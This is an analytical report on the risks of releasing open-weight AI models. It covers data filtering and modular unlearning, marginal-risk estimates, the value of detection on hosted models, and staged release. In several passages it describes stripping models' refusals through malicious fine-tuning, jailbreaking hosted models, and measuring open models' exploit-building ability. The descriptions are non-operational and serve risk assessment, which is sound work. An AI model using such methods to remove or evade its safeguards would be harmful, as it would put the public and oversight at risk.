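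Roland and colleagues built modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an uncommon programming language into a model with 800 million parameters. Removing a module had about the same effect as filtering its subject out of the training data, and this held for models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The method also replaced five training runs with one, and it worked much better than filtering when some of the sensitive data was unlabeled, which is likely in any dataset collected from the web.

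Roland and colleagues fine-tuned the models on about half a million tokens to test whether an attacker could restore a deleted subject. The models resisted about as well as filtered ones. But the attack was small, and the researchers expect a better-equipped attacker to recover part of the knowledge.

A developer could use this method to publish the model without its virology module and offer the complete version to vetted scientists on its own servers. Detection and response would still cover the most dangerous knowledge, while everyone could download the rest. The complete version may not be quite as good as an ordinary model. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports that, with a related method, the full version did only as well on biology as a model trained with 30% less computing power, and that stricter separation made its biology worse. Nobody has yet shown that either method works in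 a model as large as those companies now release.

### Why biology is easier to leave out than hacking

Filtering works best on precise knowledge that appears in few places. Only a small number of papers explain how a particular virus spreads between mammals, and a model trained without them is unlikely to work it out from unrelated text. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is why filtering succeeded for biology when it had failed for toxic language. Toxic language and phishing emails require no special knowledge, and a model can learn to produce either from text found almost anywhere.

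Even in biology the boundary is not sharp. Casper and colleagues conclude from earlier experiments that filtering an entire scientific field works better than filtering a narrow topic within it. A narrow topic shares most of its background with the surrounding field, so a model can learn much of the topic from the rest of the field unless the developer removes more than the dangerous part. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, suppressing knowledge of medicine also weakened its knowledge of biology, though only about a seventh as much.

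Hacking is harder to separate out because most of it is ordinary programming. To find a flaw in a program, a person reads the code, works out what it will do with unexpected input, and tries it. A programmer fixing a bug does the same. A developer can remove published exploits and accounts of past attacks from the training data, but it can't remove code, because writing code is one of the main things customers want from these models.

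Information in the prompt also helps a hacker more than a would-be bioweapon maker. Descriptions of known software flaws are public, and an AI agent can read one, write code, run it and use the error message to correct it within seconds. Someone working with a virus needs a laboratory, has to wait days for a result, and cannot have the model do the lab work. Filtering that removes a model's knowledge of past attacks would probably slow a hacking agent without stopping it.

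The experiments that include cybersecurity do not show whether safeguards inside the weights can prevent misuse in that field. Tamirisa and colleagues kept their model's score near chance on cybersecurity, but only on multiple-choice questions. Roland and colleagues trained their cybersecurity module on academic papers and measured how well the model predicted similar papers. A model that reads code well could fail both tests and still find a flaw in a program. Casper and colleagues list the overlap between attack and defense as an open problem.

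This result is awkward for developers because open-weight models have recently advanced most visibly in hacking. Refusal training is still the main safeguard in the weights against using a strong coding model for hacking, and it is the easiest to remove.

### Whom these safeguards stop

Filtering is most effective against someone who wants specialized biological knowledge, cannot collect it themselves and doesn't know how to retrain a model. This may describe many of the people who would gain the ability to do serious harm from an unfiltered model. Tse and colleagues call filtering one of the strongest defenses available for an open-weight release, but recommend combining it with others.

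The protection also depends on nobody publishing a version with the missing knowledge restored. People have published thousands of versions with the refusals removed, but restoring knowledge of dangerous viruses would take more effort, would interest fewer people and might lead the police to investigate the uploader, so it may happen much less often.

Even a safeguard that nobody could remove would not replace everything that hosting provides. Anthropic found the platform behind the chikungunya application because its investigators followed up on requests that the filter had blocked. If the applicants had taken the same questions to a self-hosted model that knew no virology, they would have received useless answers and tried another model, and nobody else would have known they had asked.

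## Comparing the marginal risk of open and hosted models

A person who gets useless answers from one model can try another. The harm a release adds therefore depends on what else people could have used for the same purpose and whether anyone would have been monitoring that use.

### The marginal-risk framework

Kapoor and colleagues, who listed the five properties that set open models apart, also proposed a way to estimate this added harm. They adapted it from threat modeling in computer security, and it has six steps. An analyst takes one kind of misuse at a time, because phishing and bioweapons have little in common. Applied to the man who wants to send ten thousand phishing emails, the steps look like this:

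1. *Identify the threat.* The analyst names the misuse, the people who might commit it and their resources. Here it is one man with a good graphics card who wants bank customers' passwords.
2. *Estimate the existing risk.* Without open-weight models he could write a template himself or buy one, and phishing was common long before he started.
3. *List the existing defenses.* Mail filters catch many phishing messages, whether a person or a model wrote them, and banks can stop suspicious payments.
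4. *Look for evidence of added risk.* The model might give him fluent text in languages he doesn't speak. The analyst needs evidence that this makes more people hand over their passwords, since showing that the model can write the emails is not enough.
5. *Judge how easily defenders can adapt.* Mail providers can build new filters, possibly with the same model.
6. *State the uncertainties and assumptions.* The estimate might assume, for instance, that filters will improve as fast as the models do.

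Kapoor and colleagues used these steps to review seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found the analysis incomplete in six. They judged those six insufficient to show that open models had increased the risk, but did not call them wrong.

Kapoor and colleagues also assessed the marginal risk in two cases. In early 2024, they judged it low for the automated discovery of software flaws. Attackers already had tools for this, such as fuzzers, which feed a program unexpected input until it breaks. Defenders could use language models too, and there was no evidence that criminals had used open ones successfully. They judged the marginal risk considerable for sexual images made of real people without their consent. Photoshop had long made such images possible, but a fine-tuned open model let people with no skill produce them on a laptop, and there were already victims.

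Newer evidence weakens the judgment about software flaws. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports an experiment at Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress. The code of a security fix for the Firefox browser becomes public before users receive the update, and anyone who understands the fix can work out the flaw it repairs. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Researchers ran the experiment, so it is evidence of the model's ability, not of criminal use. Kapoor and colleagues had stated, as their sixth step requires, their assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defense. Anyone redoing their analysis in 2026 would have to re-examine that assumption first.

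### The choice of baseline

Marginal risk is a difference between two expected harms:

marginal risk = harm if the developer releases the weights − harm in the baseline case.

Kapoor and colleagues mostly use existing technology as the baseline but also allow hypothetical baselines, such as the same model behind an API. The choice of baseline can determine the answer before anyone runs a test. The table lists four common baselines.

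| Baseline | What the difference includes | Likely result for a strong new model |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | Everything the model adds to public information | Small if it repeats public facts, large if it can do the work |
| Existing open-weight models | Improvement over weights people already have | Small unless the model is clearly better, cheaper or easier to use |
| Hosted model with working safeguards | Help that the safeguards would have blocked, and the loss of detection and response | Large for dangerous abilities |
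| Hosted model with bypassed safeguards | Any difference in ability, and the loss of detection and response | Small in ability, possibly large in risk |

Web search was a natural baseline when models mainly answered questions. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from early 2024 that found language models gave people little more access to the information needed for a biological attack than the internet did. That finding does not apply to an agent that writes an exploit, runs it and corrects its own mistakes, because a search engine does none of those things.

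Comparing a new open model with existing open models leaves out detection, since people can self-host either. That is reasonable if the existing models are about as good. If the new model is much stronger, the comparison will show its added ability, but not how much of the danger the developer could have avoided by hosting it instead.

An open release looks considerably worse when compared with a hosted model whose safeguards work. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes open models as a few months behind the best closed ones on capability and far behind on safety. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop exploits, and that they blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models used for comparison. However, GLM-5.2 may resist jailbreaks better than the other Chinese open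 models CAISI tested.

An open model and a jailbroken hosted model can give a criminal the same help but carry different risks, because a jailbreak doesn't remove the user from the provider's records. Supporters of open release often reply that people jailbreak hosted models all the time, so the fairer baseline is a hosted model whose safeguards have already failed. They have a point, and Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed models are safer without examining how well their defenses work. But even though Claude fully complied with the requests of the extortionist of 2025, Anthropic still found him and banned him.

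A developer deciding whether to release its model's weights should compare release with what would happen if it kept them. If it would sell access through an API instead, the comparison should include the API's failures to stop misuse. If a rival is about to publish an equally good model, the comparison should include that model too, though the developer has an obvious motive for believing that one is coming.

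### What detection is worth in an invented example

Suppose a man plans 100 separate fraud operations. On a hosted model, the provider has a 20% chance of detecting each one, and bans him when it does. Half of all bans keep him out for good, and after the others he comes back under a new name. Each operation then has a 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% chance of ending in a lasting ban. If the provider catches an operation only after he has finished it, the average number he completes is

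(1 − 0.9<sup>100</sup>) / 0.1 ≈ 10.

A fraudster using a hosted model might complete 10 of 100 planned scams before the provider detects him and closes his account. With an equally capable open-weight model on his own computer, he could complete all 100, committing ten times as much fraud even though the model is no better at it.

Now suppose he plans one large attack, which needs 20 sessions of preparation with the same chances of detection. On the hosted model, he has a 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 12%, chance of finishing them without a lasting ban, while on the open model he always finishes. Even a ban that doesn't last can help, because the provider has seen what he is working on and may be able to warn the target. The chance that it notices him at least once is 1 − 0.8<sup>20</sup>, or about 99%.

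If someone misusing the model needs only one session, he escapes a lasting ban 90% of the time on the hosted model and 100% of the time on the open one, a difference of only 10 percentage points. Detection may also come too late, since he already has his answer. The provider has to block such requests as they arrive.

These results depend heavily on the invented rates. The next table changes them one at a time.

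| Chance of detecting an operation or session | Share of bans that stick | Average operations completed out of 100 | Chance that a 20-session attack escapes a lasting ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 10 | 12% |
| 20% | 10% | 43 | 67% |
| 2% | 50% | 63 | 82% |
| No detection | None | 100 | 100% |

Poor detection still prevents a good deal of repeated crime. A provider that notices only one operation in 50 stops more than a third of the man's operations, because he has to evade detection so many times. Poor detection does much less against the 20-session attack. The quality of a provider's detection therefore matters more for preventing a few very serious attacks than for preventing bulk fraud.

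Real operations, like repeated attempts to get past a safeguard, are not independent, because both the man and the investigators learn from each ban. The example also treats every operation as equally harmful, but a provider is probably more likely to notice the large ones.

### When an equally capable open model already exists

The example so far assumes the abuser has only one model to use. If an equally capable open model is already available, he can download it after he is banned and use it for his remaining 90 operations, or use it from the beginning.

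Not everyone will. Suppose, again only for illustration, that 60% of abusers switch to the open model from the start and the rest stay with the hosted one. The average number of completed operations rises from 10 to

0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 100 = 64.

A second company then releases an equally good open model. The share who switch rises to 65%, and the average rises to 68.5 operations per abuser. The second release added only 4.5 operations per abuser, compared with 54 for the first, even though the two models are equally dangerous. The second company can therefore truthfully say that its release made little difference.

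Hosted monitoring also becomes less protective after the first open release, preventing only 36 operations per abuser instead of 90. A hosted provider could double its staff of investigators and still not affect the people who have switched to an open model.

Uren (2026) goes further in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, arguing that the dispute over who should have access to Anthropic's Mythos models became pointless as open models caught up. He was writing about a call to action from the Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies, which he interprets as a sign that they no longer expect to limit offensive AI to well-meaning users.

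Some abusers move to open models, as the operator of the virology platform did after Anthropic's bans. But many stay on hosted models, including some with strong reasons to leave. The spies, extortionists and propagandists in Anthropic's reports were using Claude when capable open models were already available. They may have wanted the best model, lacked the hardware, or not thought about the logs. Calling detection on hosted models "moot" is too strong while the best hosted models are ahead of open ones and a fair number of abusers prefer them.

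A second release can also matter more than its test scores suggest, for instance by making the same ability cheaper. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute compared costs on hacking tasks that both models in a pair could solve every time. At the developers' advertised prices, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, so an attacker with a fixed budget could make about 45 attempts with the open model for each one with the closed model. Self-hosting costs differ from those prices, but cost will still matter to an attacker who needs many tries.

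### OpenAI's assessment of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI attacked the larger of the two models, gpt-oss-120b, and reported the method and results in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. The researchers assumed an adversary with expertise, good training software and millions of dollars for computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. Few criminals fit that description, so the results were meant to approximate an upper limit.

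The team first removed the model's refusals with reinforcement learning, a kind of training that in this case rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. The refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities.

They then tried to make the model as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, they trained it to browse the web while it worked and gave it specialist questions to practice on. They also had OpenAI's o3 model insert errors into published laboratory protocols so that gpt-oss could learn to find them. For hacking, they trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a deliberately flawed program to find hidden text.

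The researchers compared the results with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's hosted model o3. In the biology tests, they used a version of o3 that complied with every request, to approximate what an attacker might get by jailbreaking o3 or by splitting a dangerous request into harmless-looking parts. In the hacking tests, they used the ordinary o3 because it refused only 0.7% of the time.

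In biology, the modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's tests and did worse on the others. On tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, it did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek's model with browsing. It was generally the strongest open model in these tests. On most of them, however, at least one existing open model scored as well or nearly as well as the version planned for release did without browsing.

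The extra training hardly improved the models' hacking. No version of gpt-oss did better than o3, and every model failed every simulated network attack unless it had hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon, which training on security puzzles did not fix.

OpenAI concluded that the marginal risk was small, and the results contributed to its decision to release. The comparison with other open models supports that conclusion fairly well, because the researchers did not give those models the same malicious fine-tuning. They therefore probably underestimated what attackers could already do, and the true increase in ability may have been smaller than the one they measured.

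The comparison with o3 is less reassuring. A version of o3 that never refuses is a sensible stand-in for the *ability* an attacker gets from a jailbroken hosted model, but a real attacker using o3 would still have needed an OpenAI account. An attacker who needed many sessions might have preferred a slightly weaker model that nobody could take away. The researchers recognized this problem and, because OpenAI could do so little after release, gave more weight than in earlier releases to the change in malicious ability compared with existing technology. But they did not estimate how much the loss of detection added to the risk.

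They calculated that gpt-oss would need about 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level hacking challenges. They thought that many attempts might be practical for a well-funded group searching open-source code in private, but would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live network. If the model were hosted, the provider would also have a record of each attempt, whereas someone with a downloaded copy can make them all without any AI company seeing them.

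### Thinking Machines' assessment of Inkling

In 2026, Thinking Machines Lab used a narrower comparison for Inkling and Inkling-Small, the predecessors of the model it later released in stages. According to *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the company asked whether the weights would add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. It acknowledged that neither model was among the most capable in the world.

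The company tested the models in three ways. Its staff ran evaluations on weapons knowledge, hacking and general misuse, including harmful prompts paired with similar-looking innocent ones, in 17 languages and in text, images and audio. Four outside organizations tested Inkling before release: Scale AI for general misuse, Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users, FAR.AI for dangerous weapons and hacking abilities, and Apollo Research for scheming and sabotage. The company also fine-tuned both models to comply with harmful requests, because it did not regard refusals as a lasting safeguard for an open release.

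The versions without refusals remained comparable to existing open models and gave no new help with weapons or hacking. The outside testers found no abilities that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond what these existing models already allowed. Thinking Machines therefore concluded that release was unlikely to add material risk. The post summarizes the results without scores, so readers can't judge how close the comparisons were.

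OpenAI compared gpt-oss with a hosted model as well as with open ones, while the Inkling assessment uses only existing open models. That makes sense if displacement works as in the invented example, where anyone who would misuse a self-hosted Inkling could already misuse an equally good model. But Thinking Machines called the finding that a model does not advance dangerous capabilities "important but not sufficient", and also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, its ease of customization or its accessibility would make harmful abilities easier to use. It expects to need a different approach as its models get closer to the frontier, where there will be no equally capable open model for comparison.

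### How long monitored access is the only access

The best closed models are still ahead of the best open ones. Until an open model catches up with a particular ability, everyone who wants that ability has to go through a company that can log requests and ban accounts, unless somebody steals the weights. After that, they can use the open model instead. The lag between closed and open models is therefore how long detection and response cover all use of a new ability.

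The lag between open and hosted models is best measured for hacking. In July 2026 AISI put it at four to seven months, based on two kinds of test, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. On 70 separate hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. AISI also tested models on a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where an attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in that test as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI had not tried hard to get the best performance out of the open models, so the true lag may have been slightly shorter.

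Epoch AI reached a similar figure using a different method. It combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which test exploit building, into a single index. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found that GLM-5.3 matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* dates this result to October 16, 2026.

AISI tested a newer open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in December. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models performed similarly on three new simulated networks with stronger security. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June and Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro in November, so the open-weight model lagged by about five months. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network.

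The estimated lag is somewhat different for general ability. Epoch AI calculated in May that open models had been four months behind on average since January. Raschka measured a lag of 93 days for K3.1 Pro and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo on December 3. The table lists the main estimates.

| Test | Open-weight model | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|
| Separate hacking tasks, AISI | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
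| Simulated network attack, AISI | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Index of hacking benchmarks, Barry | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Newer simulated networks, AISI | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months |
| General ability, CAISI | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| General ability, Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 3 months |

No single figure for the gap between open and hosted models suits every purpose. CAISI's tests put GLM-5.2 further behind in general ability than in hacking, while Epoch AI's averages suggest that open models as a group are further behind in hacking. Some tests also show a gap that is hard to express in months. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports a British and American evaluation in which Kimi K3 scored 32.2% and the leading US models averaged 76.2%. That was in July, when GLM-5.2 looked only a few months behind on AISI's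 tests.

Defenders have less time than the full lag between closed and open models, because they first need access to the closed model and then have to find the flaws, write the fixes and get people to install them. The organizations that received Mythos Preview in April had about five months before Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which was nearly as good at building exploits, and a hospital that was not among them had less time.

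An attacker with ordinary equipment has to wait longer. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from up to a year earlier. An attacker who can rent a server for a few days does not have to wait for a model that small.

### Small increments that add up

A long series of releases can make a dangerous ability available to everyone even if each release passes a marginal-risk test. Suppose that developers may publish any model up to 5% more capable at hacking, on some agreed scale, than the best open model already available. After ten releases at that limit, the best open model is 1.05<sup>10</sup>, or about 1.63, times as capable as at the start. Every release follows the rule, because each one raises the baseline for the next.

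OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* acknowledges this problem in its own method. It advises developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk, so that a series of releases does not gradually reach a high or critical level of risk without any one of them appearing to increase it much.

Something like this seems to have happened in hacking. In August 2025, gpt-oss could not complete any of OpenAI's simulated network attacks without hints. By the end of 2026, K3.1 Pro was performing about as well as Mythos 5 on AISI's simulated attacks. The two sets of tests are different, but open models almost certainly got better at hacking. AISI found that the lag had "broadly held" since July while the hacking ability of open models had increased. The risk from open models can therefore rise even when the lag stays the same, because the leading models are improving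 quickly.

The usual remedy for a shifting baseline is to fix it, for example by comparing every new model with the tools available on a certain date, or to set an absolute limit on what an open model may be able to do. With a fixed baseline, however, a company may have to withhold a small improvement because of a danger created mostly by others, and withholding it will not remove any earlier models already on thousands of computers.

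### How much credit hosted safeguards deserve

The case for hosting depends on detection rates that nobody outside the companies knows. In the invented example, a 20% chance of detection left the abuser with 10 operations, while a 2% chance left him with 63. The published cases are consistent with either rate.

Kapoor and colleagues give a good reason to doubt the higher figure in the case of hacking. They thought it unclear whether providers could reliably tell an attacker from a security tester when both ask a model to find flaws in a program. The Chinese espionage group of 2025 exploited this difficulty, and it might have passed for a security firm if it had sent its requests more slowly.

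A provider could measure its detection rate by hiring testers to carry out realistic but harmless operations from ordinary accounts, without telling its investigators, and then publishing the share of operations they detected. The result would depend on how well the testers imitated real criminals, and would not show how many banned users return. It would still be much better than the present evidence, and would help a developer estimate the protection it gives up by releasing weights.

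Until then, it would be a mistake to assume either that providers of hosted models catch most misuse or that hosting has no benefit because jailbreaks exist.

### What defenders gain from open models

Open models also help people trying to prevent attacks. For example, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 after the July break-in. Thinking Machines points out that the winning team in an AI security competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, fine-tuned a model to find and repair software flaws. OpenAI has also turned gpt-oss into safety classifiers that other companies can run.

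A fair estimate measures these benefits against the same baseline as the harms. A defender usually loses little by using a hosted model. A hospital checking its own software, for example, has no reason to fear a ban. Open weights offer it further benefits, such as keeping patient records on its own machines, avoiding mistaken refusals or training the model on its own systems. A provider can supply some of these by fine-tuning a customer's version on servers the provider controls. An attacker with open weights gains all these benefits and also escapes detection.

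Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, gives more weight to the defensive side. In early October he had argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos as open weights in April. He expected that attacks would have increased, but that existing trouble would have accelerated rather than reached a new level of danger. His main evidence was that the month after GLM-5.3's release was quiet.

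Later that month, a rush of critical flaws surfaced in widely used software, including PHP2Shell and one in GitLab, and people began calling the period "Black October". Lambert then wrote that he largely stood by his argument but was nervous about it, and wondered whether "fine" had been the right word for an expensive and difficult period of repairs. He still thinks open models help balance attack and defense.

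The flaws disclosed in October do not settle how much risk open models add beyond hosted ones. People who disclose a flaw are generally trying to get it fixed, so a rise in disclosures may mean that defenders are working harder. A count of disclosures also does not separate the contribution of open models from that of hosted ones. Lambert also stresses that an exploit is only one step in an attack. One of the Firefox exploits that Epoch AI built with GLM-5.3 could copy files from a visitor's computer, but a criminal would still have to set up a malicious website and get people to visit it.

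That example also shows where defenders are at a disadvantage. The attack started from a fix that Firefox's developers had already written. A better model might have helped them write it sooner, but an attacker could use GLM-5.3 on the code as soon as it was published, while users remained vulnerable until they received the update.

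## Deciding whether and how to release weights

A company that hosts its model can restrict a dangerous ability while people install updates, and can change its mind if it misjudged the danger. It can do neither once it has published the weights. A developer considering an open release should therefore test the model without its safeguards, accept less danger than it would in a hosted model, and be more willing to wait.

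### Testing what people could make of the weights

Before releasing a model's weights, a developer needs to know what the model could do for someone who had removed its refusals. A misuse test in which the model refuses doesn't measure this, although a refusal is a good result for a hosted model. OpenAI and Thinking Machines both removed refusals before testing gpt-oss and Inkling.

In a framework that Z.ai helped write, Tse and colleagues call worst-case testing under malicious fine-tuning a necessary step for an open release. They also want tests of other modifications, such as direct edits to the weights, compression, merging with another model, and distillation, in which a new model learns from the old one's answers. They want outside auditors to have full access to the weights, because an auditor who can only send prompts cannot try most of these.

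Tse and colleagues cite Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues' *Open Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (2026) for the general principle that developers should design evaluations for open releases instead of borrowing those made for closed models. They would match the amount of testing to the danger. A release that exceeds the best closed models would get the most intensive testing and an outside audit, and one that equals them would get standard tests. One well below them would need much less, so a university releasing a small translation model would not have to pay for a bioweapons study.

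Test results also go out of date. Tse and colleagues recommend testing again after any material change in the training data, post-training, tools or manner of release. For example, Z.ai made GLM-5.3 from GLM-5.2 by post-training alone. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the score on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits against hardened software, rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. Z.ai had trained the model to find flaws and apparently did not intend so large a gain in exploiting them.

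### A lower threshold than for hosting

Suppose that a model would lead to some amount of harm, *H*, if it had no safeguards at all. Hosting it prevents a share *s* of that harm through filters, detection and response. After an open release, only the safeguards in the weights remain, and they prevent a smaller share, *t*. A developer willing to accept harm up to a limit *L* can then

host the model if *H* ≤ *L* / (1 − *s*), and release the weights if *H* ≤ *L* / (1 − *t*).

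If *L* is 10 units, *s* is 60% and *t* is 10%, the developer can host a model with a potential harm of up to 25 units but should publish a model's weights only if its potential harm is no more than about 11. If hosting prevents just 20% of the harm, the hosting threshold falls to 12.5, close to the threshold for publishing. The case for a much lower publishing threshold therefore depends on hosted safeguards working well, and outsiders have little evidence of how well they work.

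Tse and colleagues reach the same conclusion without a formula. They judge a model's danger by the setting in which people use it, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how well society can withstand the harm. Publishing the weights makes the setting riskier and adds possible misusers, even if the model's abilities stay the same. Possible misusers range from ordinary users, who rely on published jailbreaks, to groups with as much money and skill as the developer. Since one skilled team can remove the safeguards and share the result with everyone else, a developer has to set its threshold with the most capable misusers in mind.

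They add that the threshold could rise over time if outside researchers find and fix problems, or if defenders use the model well.

### What it is worth to be able to wait

A developer who hosts a model can still release its weights later, but can't recall them once they are released, so waiting has a value that a simple comparison of benefits and harms leaves out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous. Releasing its weights would bring 10 units of benefit beyond hosting, and would cause 40 units of harm if the model is dangerous. The expected value of releasing today is 10 − 0.2 × 40 = 2 units, so release looks worthwhile under the simple comparison.

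The developer could instead host the model for a few months and lose 1 unit of value by delaying the benefits. If the developer then knew for certain whether the model was dangerous, it would release the model only if it was safe, and the average value would be 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7 units.

In practice the developer might miss the danger. Call its chance of discovering a real danger *d*, the probability of danger *p*, the harm *H*, the benefit *B* and the cost of delay *c*. If the developer never mistakes a safe model for a dangerous one, the gain from waiting is

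*p* × *d* × (*H* − *B*) − *c*.

With the numbers above, this comes to 6*d* − 1, so waiting is worthwhile if the developer has more than a one in six chance of discovering the danger. A delay that reveals nothing is a net loss, so waiting helps only if the developer uses the time to look for dangers and is prepared to cancel the release.

A company has much less reason to delay a hosted launch than an open-weight release, because it can put the hosted model online, watch what happens and withdraw it if necessary.

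Thinking Machines argues that a model held back today can become less risky to release as defenses improve. But researchers and small companies go without the weights in the meantime, and the delay helps less once someone else has published an equally capable model.

### Three risk zones

The framework that Z.ai and Concordia AI published in November 2026 sorts models into three zones.

| Zone | Risk | What the developer should do |
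|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even for uncensored or maliciously fine-tuned versions | Publish the weights with documentation, and follow public feedback |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with safeguards from the developer and hosting platforms | Restrict access or widen it in steps, for example by hosting the model while evaluating a weight release |
| Red | Unacceptable, because the model crosses a red line in an area such as cyberattacks or biological threats | Suspend or postpone the release and evaluate the model again |

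To count a model as green, the developer has to be comfortable with the worst version that anyone might make of it. A company can keep a yellow model on its servers indefinitely, with identity checks and filters, but most of those measures stop working once it publishes the weights. It therefore has to wait to publish them until the risk has fallen enough for the model to count as green. Otherwise, it is releasing a model that its own rules say it should restrict.

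Tse and colleagues let developers use their overall judgment to decide which zone a model belongs in, instead of setting a test for each factor. Two honest companies could therefore put the same model in different zones, and a company that wants to release would be tempted to choose green. If a developer decides after release that a model belonged in the red zone, the framework offers only a recommendation that hosts, platforms and others respond.

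### Staged release and hosted fine-tuning

In a staged release, the developer learns from each group of users before admitting the next, while it can still shut the model off. Thinking Machines describes a path that starts with API access for a few people, moves to monitored public access, and may end with open weights. It wants each step, including the release of weights, to depend on evidence from the one before.

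A developer can offer *hosted fine-tuning* as a step between providing an API and releasing the weights. The user supplies training data and chooses how to train, and the provider trains a copy of the model on its own machines. The user can then prompt that copy but never receives its weights. Thinking Machines sells such a service, Tinker, and argues that it provides most of the benefits of openness. The provider can monitor use, keep filters in place and revoke access. It may also learn what further training brings out in the model, which an ordinary API does not show.

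A hosted fine-tuning service carries more risk than an ordinary API. Tse and colleagues warn that customers can use fine-tuning to override a hosted model's safeguards, and that even training on harmless data sometimes accidentally makes a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. A careful provider would test each fine-tuned model before letting the customer use it. The service also fails to meet the needs of some legitimate customers who wanted open weights so they could keep their data in-house. A hospital, for example, would have to send its patient records to the provider.

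| Stage | What the developer can learn | What it can still do about misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Vetted partners | What the model can do, and which software flaws need fixing | Almost everything, with few users to watch |
| Monitored public API | How people use and misuse the model | Ban, patch and withdraw |
| Hosted fine-tuning | What customers' changes bring out | Ban, patch and withdraw |
| Download for approved users | Who received a copy | Refuse new applicants, but not recall copies |
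| Open weights | What outsiders report | Warn people and publish a safer successor |

The main loss of detection and response comes at the fourth stage, when the first copy of the weights leaves the company. Meta's experience with LLaMA 1 showed that restricting access to approved users does little after that.

Thinking Machines says it has not settled what evidence should justify moving to the next stage, what should pause a release, or how to measure whether the world is ready. Without answers, a staged release can move forward on a fixed schedule whatever the evidence shows. A developer could write down its stop conditions before the first stage, such as not publishing the weights if simple jailbreaks usually work and the model can build complete exploits.

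### How Z.ai released GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company warned of the model's skill at finding and exploiting flaws, and said it would withhold the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls. Customers could use the model through an API and a coding subscription from the first day, according to Spheron, which writes guides to running models on rented processors. KrASIA reports that Z.ai initially limited the most sensitive security functions to selected partners and verified users.

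Some partners must have started testing before the announcement, because Z.ai already had results to publish. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) names Tsinghua and Nankai universities as partners, along with several Chinese security companies, including Qi An Xin and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab. The tests found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) adds that 1,097 were of medium to high severity and some were about 40 years old.

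The weights most likely came out on August 28, though sources disagree. Spheron reports that the model's Hugging Face page was a placeholder until the files appeared at 15:22 UTC that day. The date noze gives, August 25, is when Z.ai created the page, according to Hugging Face's record of the model. Interconnects' index gives September 4, which matches the date of the last change to the page.

The confusion about size and licence arose because Z.ai released two models. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters and its own licence, while GLM-5.3-Flash has 321 billion parameters and the MIT licence.

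The GLM-5.3 licence is nearly as permissive as the MIT licence, but it restricts the largest companies that sell access to the model. If such a company and its affiliates take in more than $10 billion over twelve months, it must first pass a security review by Z.ai. This gives Z.ai some influence over the largest hosts, where somebody could still watch for misuse, but none over smaller hosts or people who run the model themselves. Anyone can download the weights without approval, so Z.ai has no list of approved users. According to noze, the main model had 94,403 downloads by September 2, and a compressed version from another publisher had another 74,544.

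### What outside testers found

The US government's CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on September 17. CAISI called it the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far and judged it to be about four months behind the leading American systems, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

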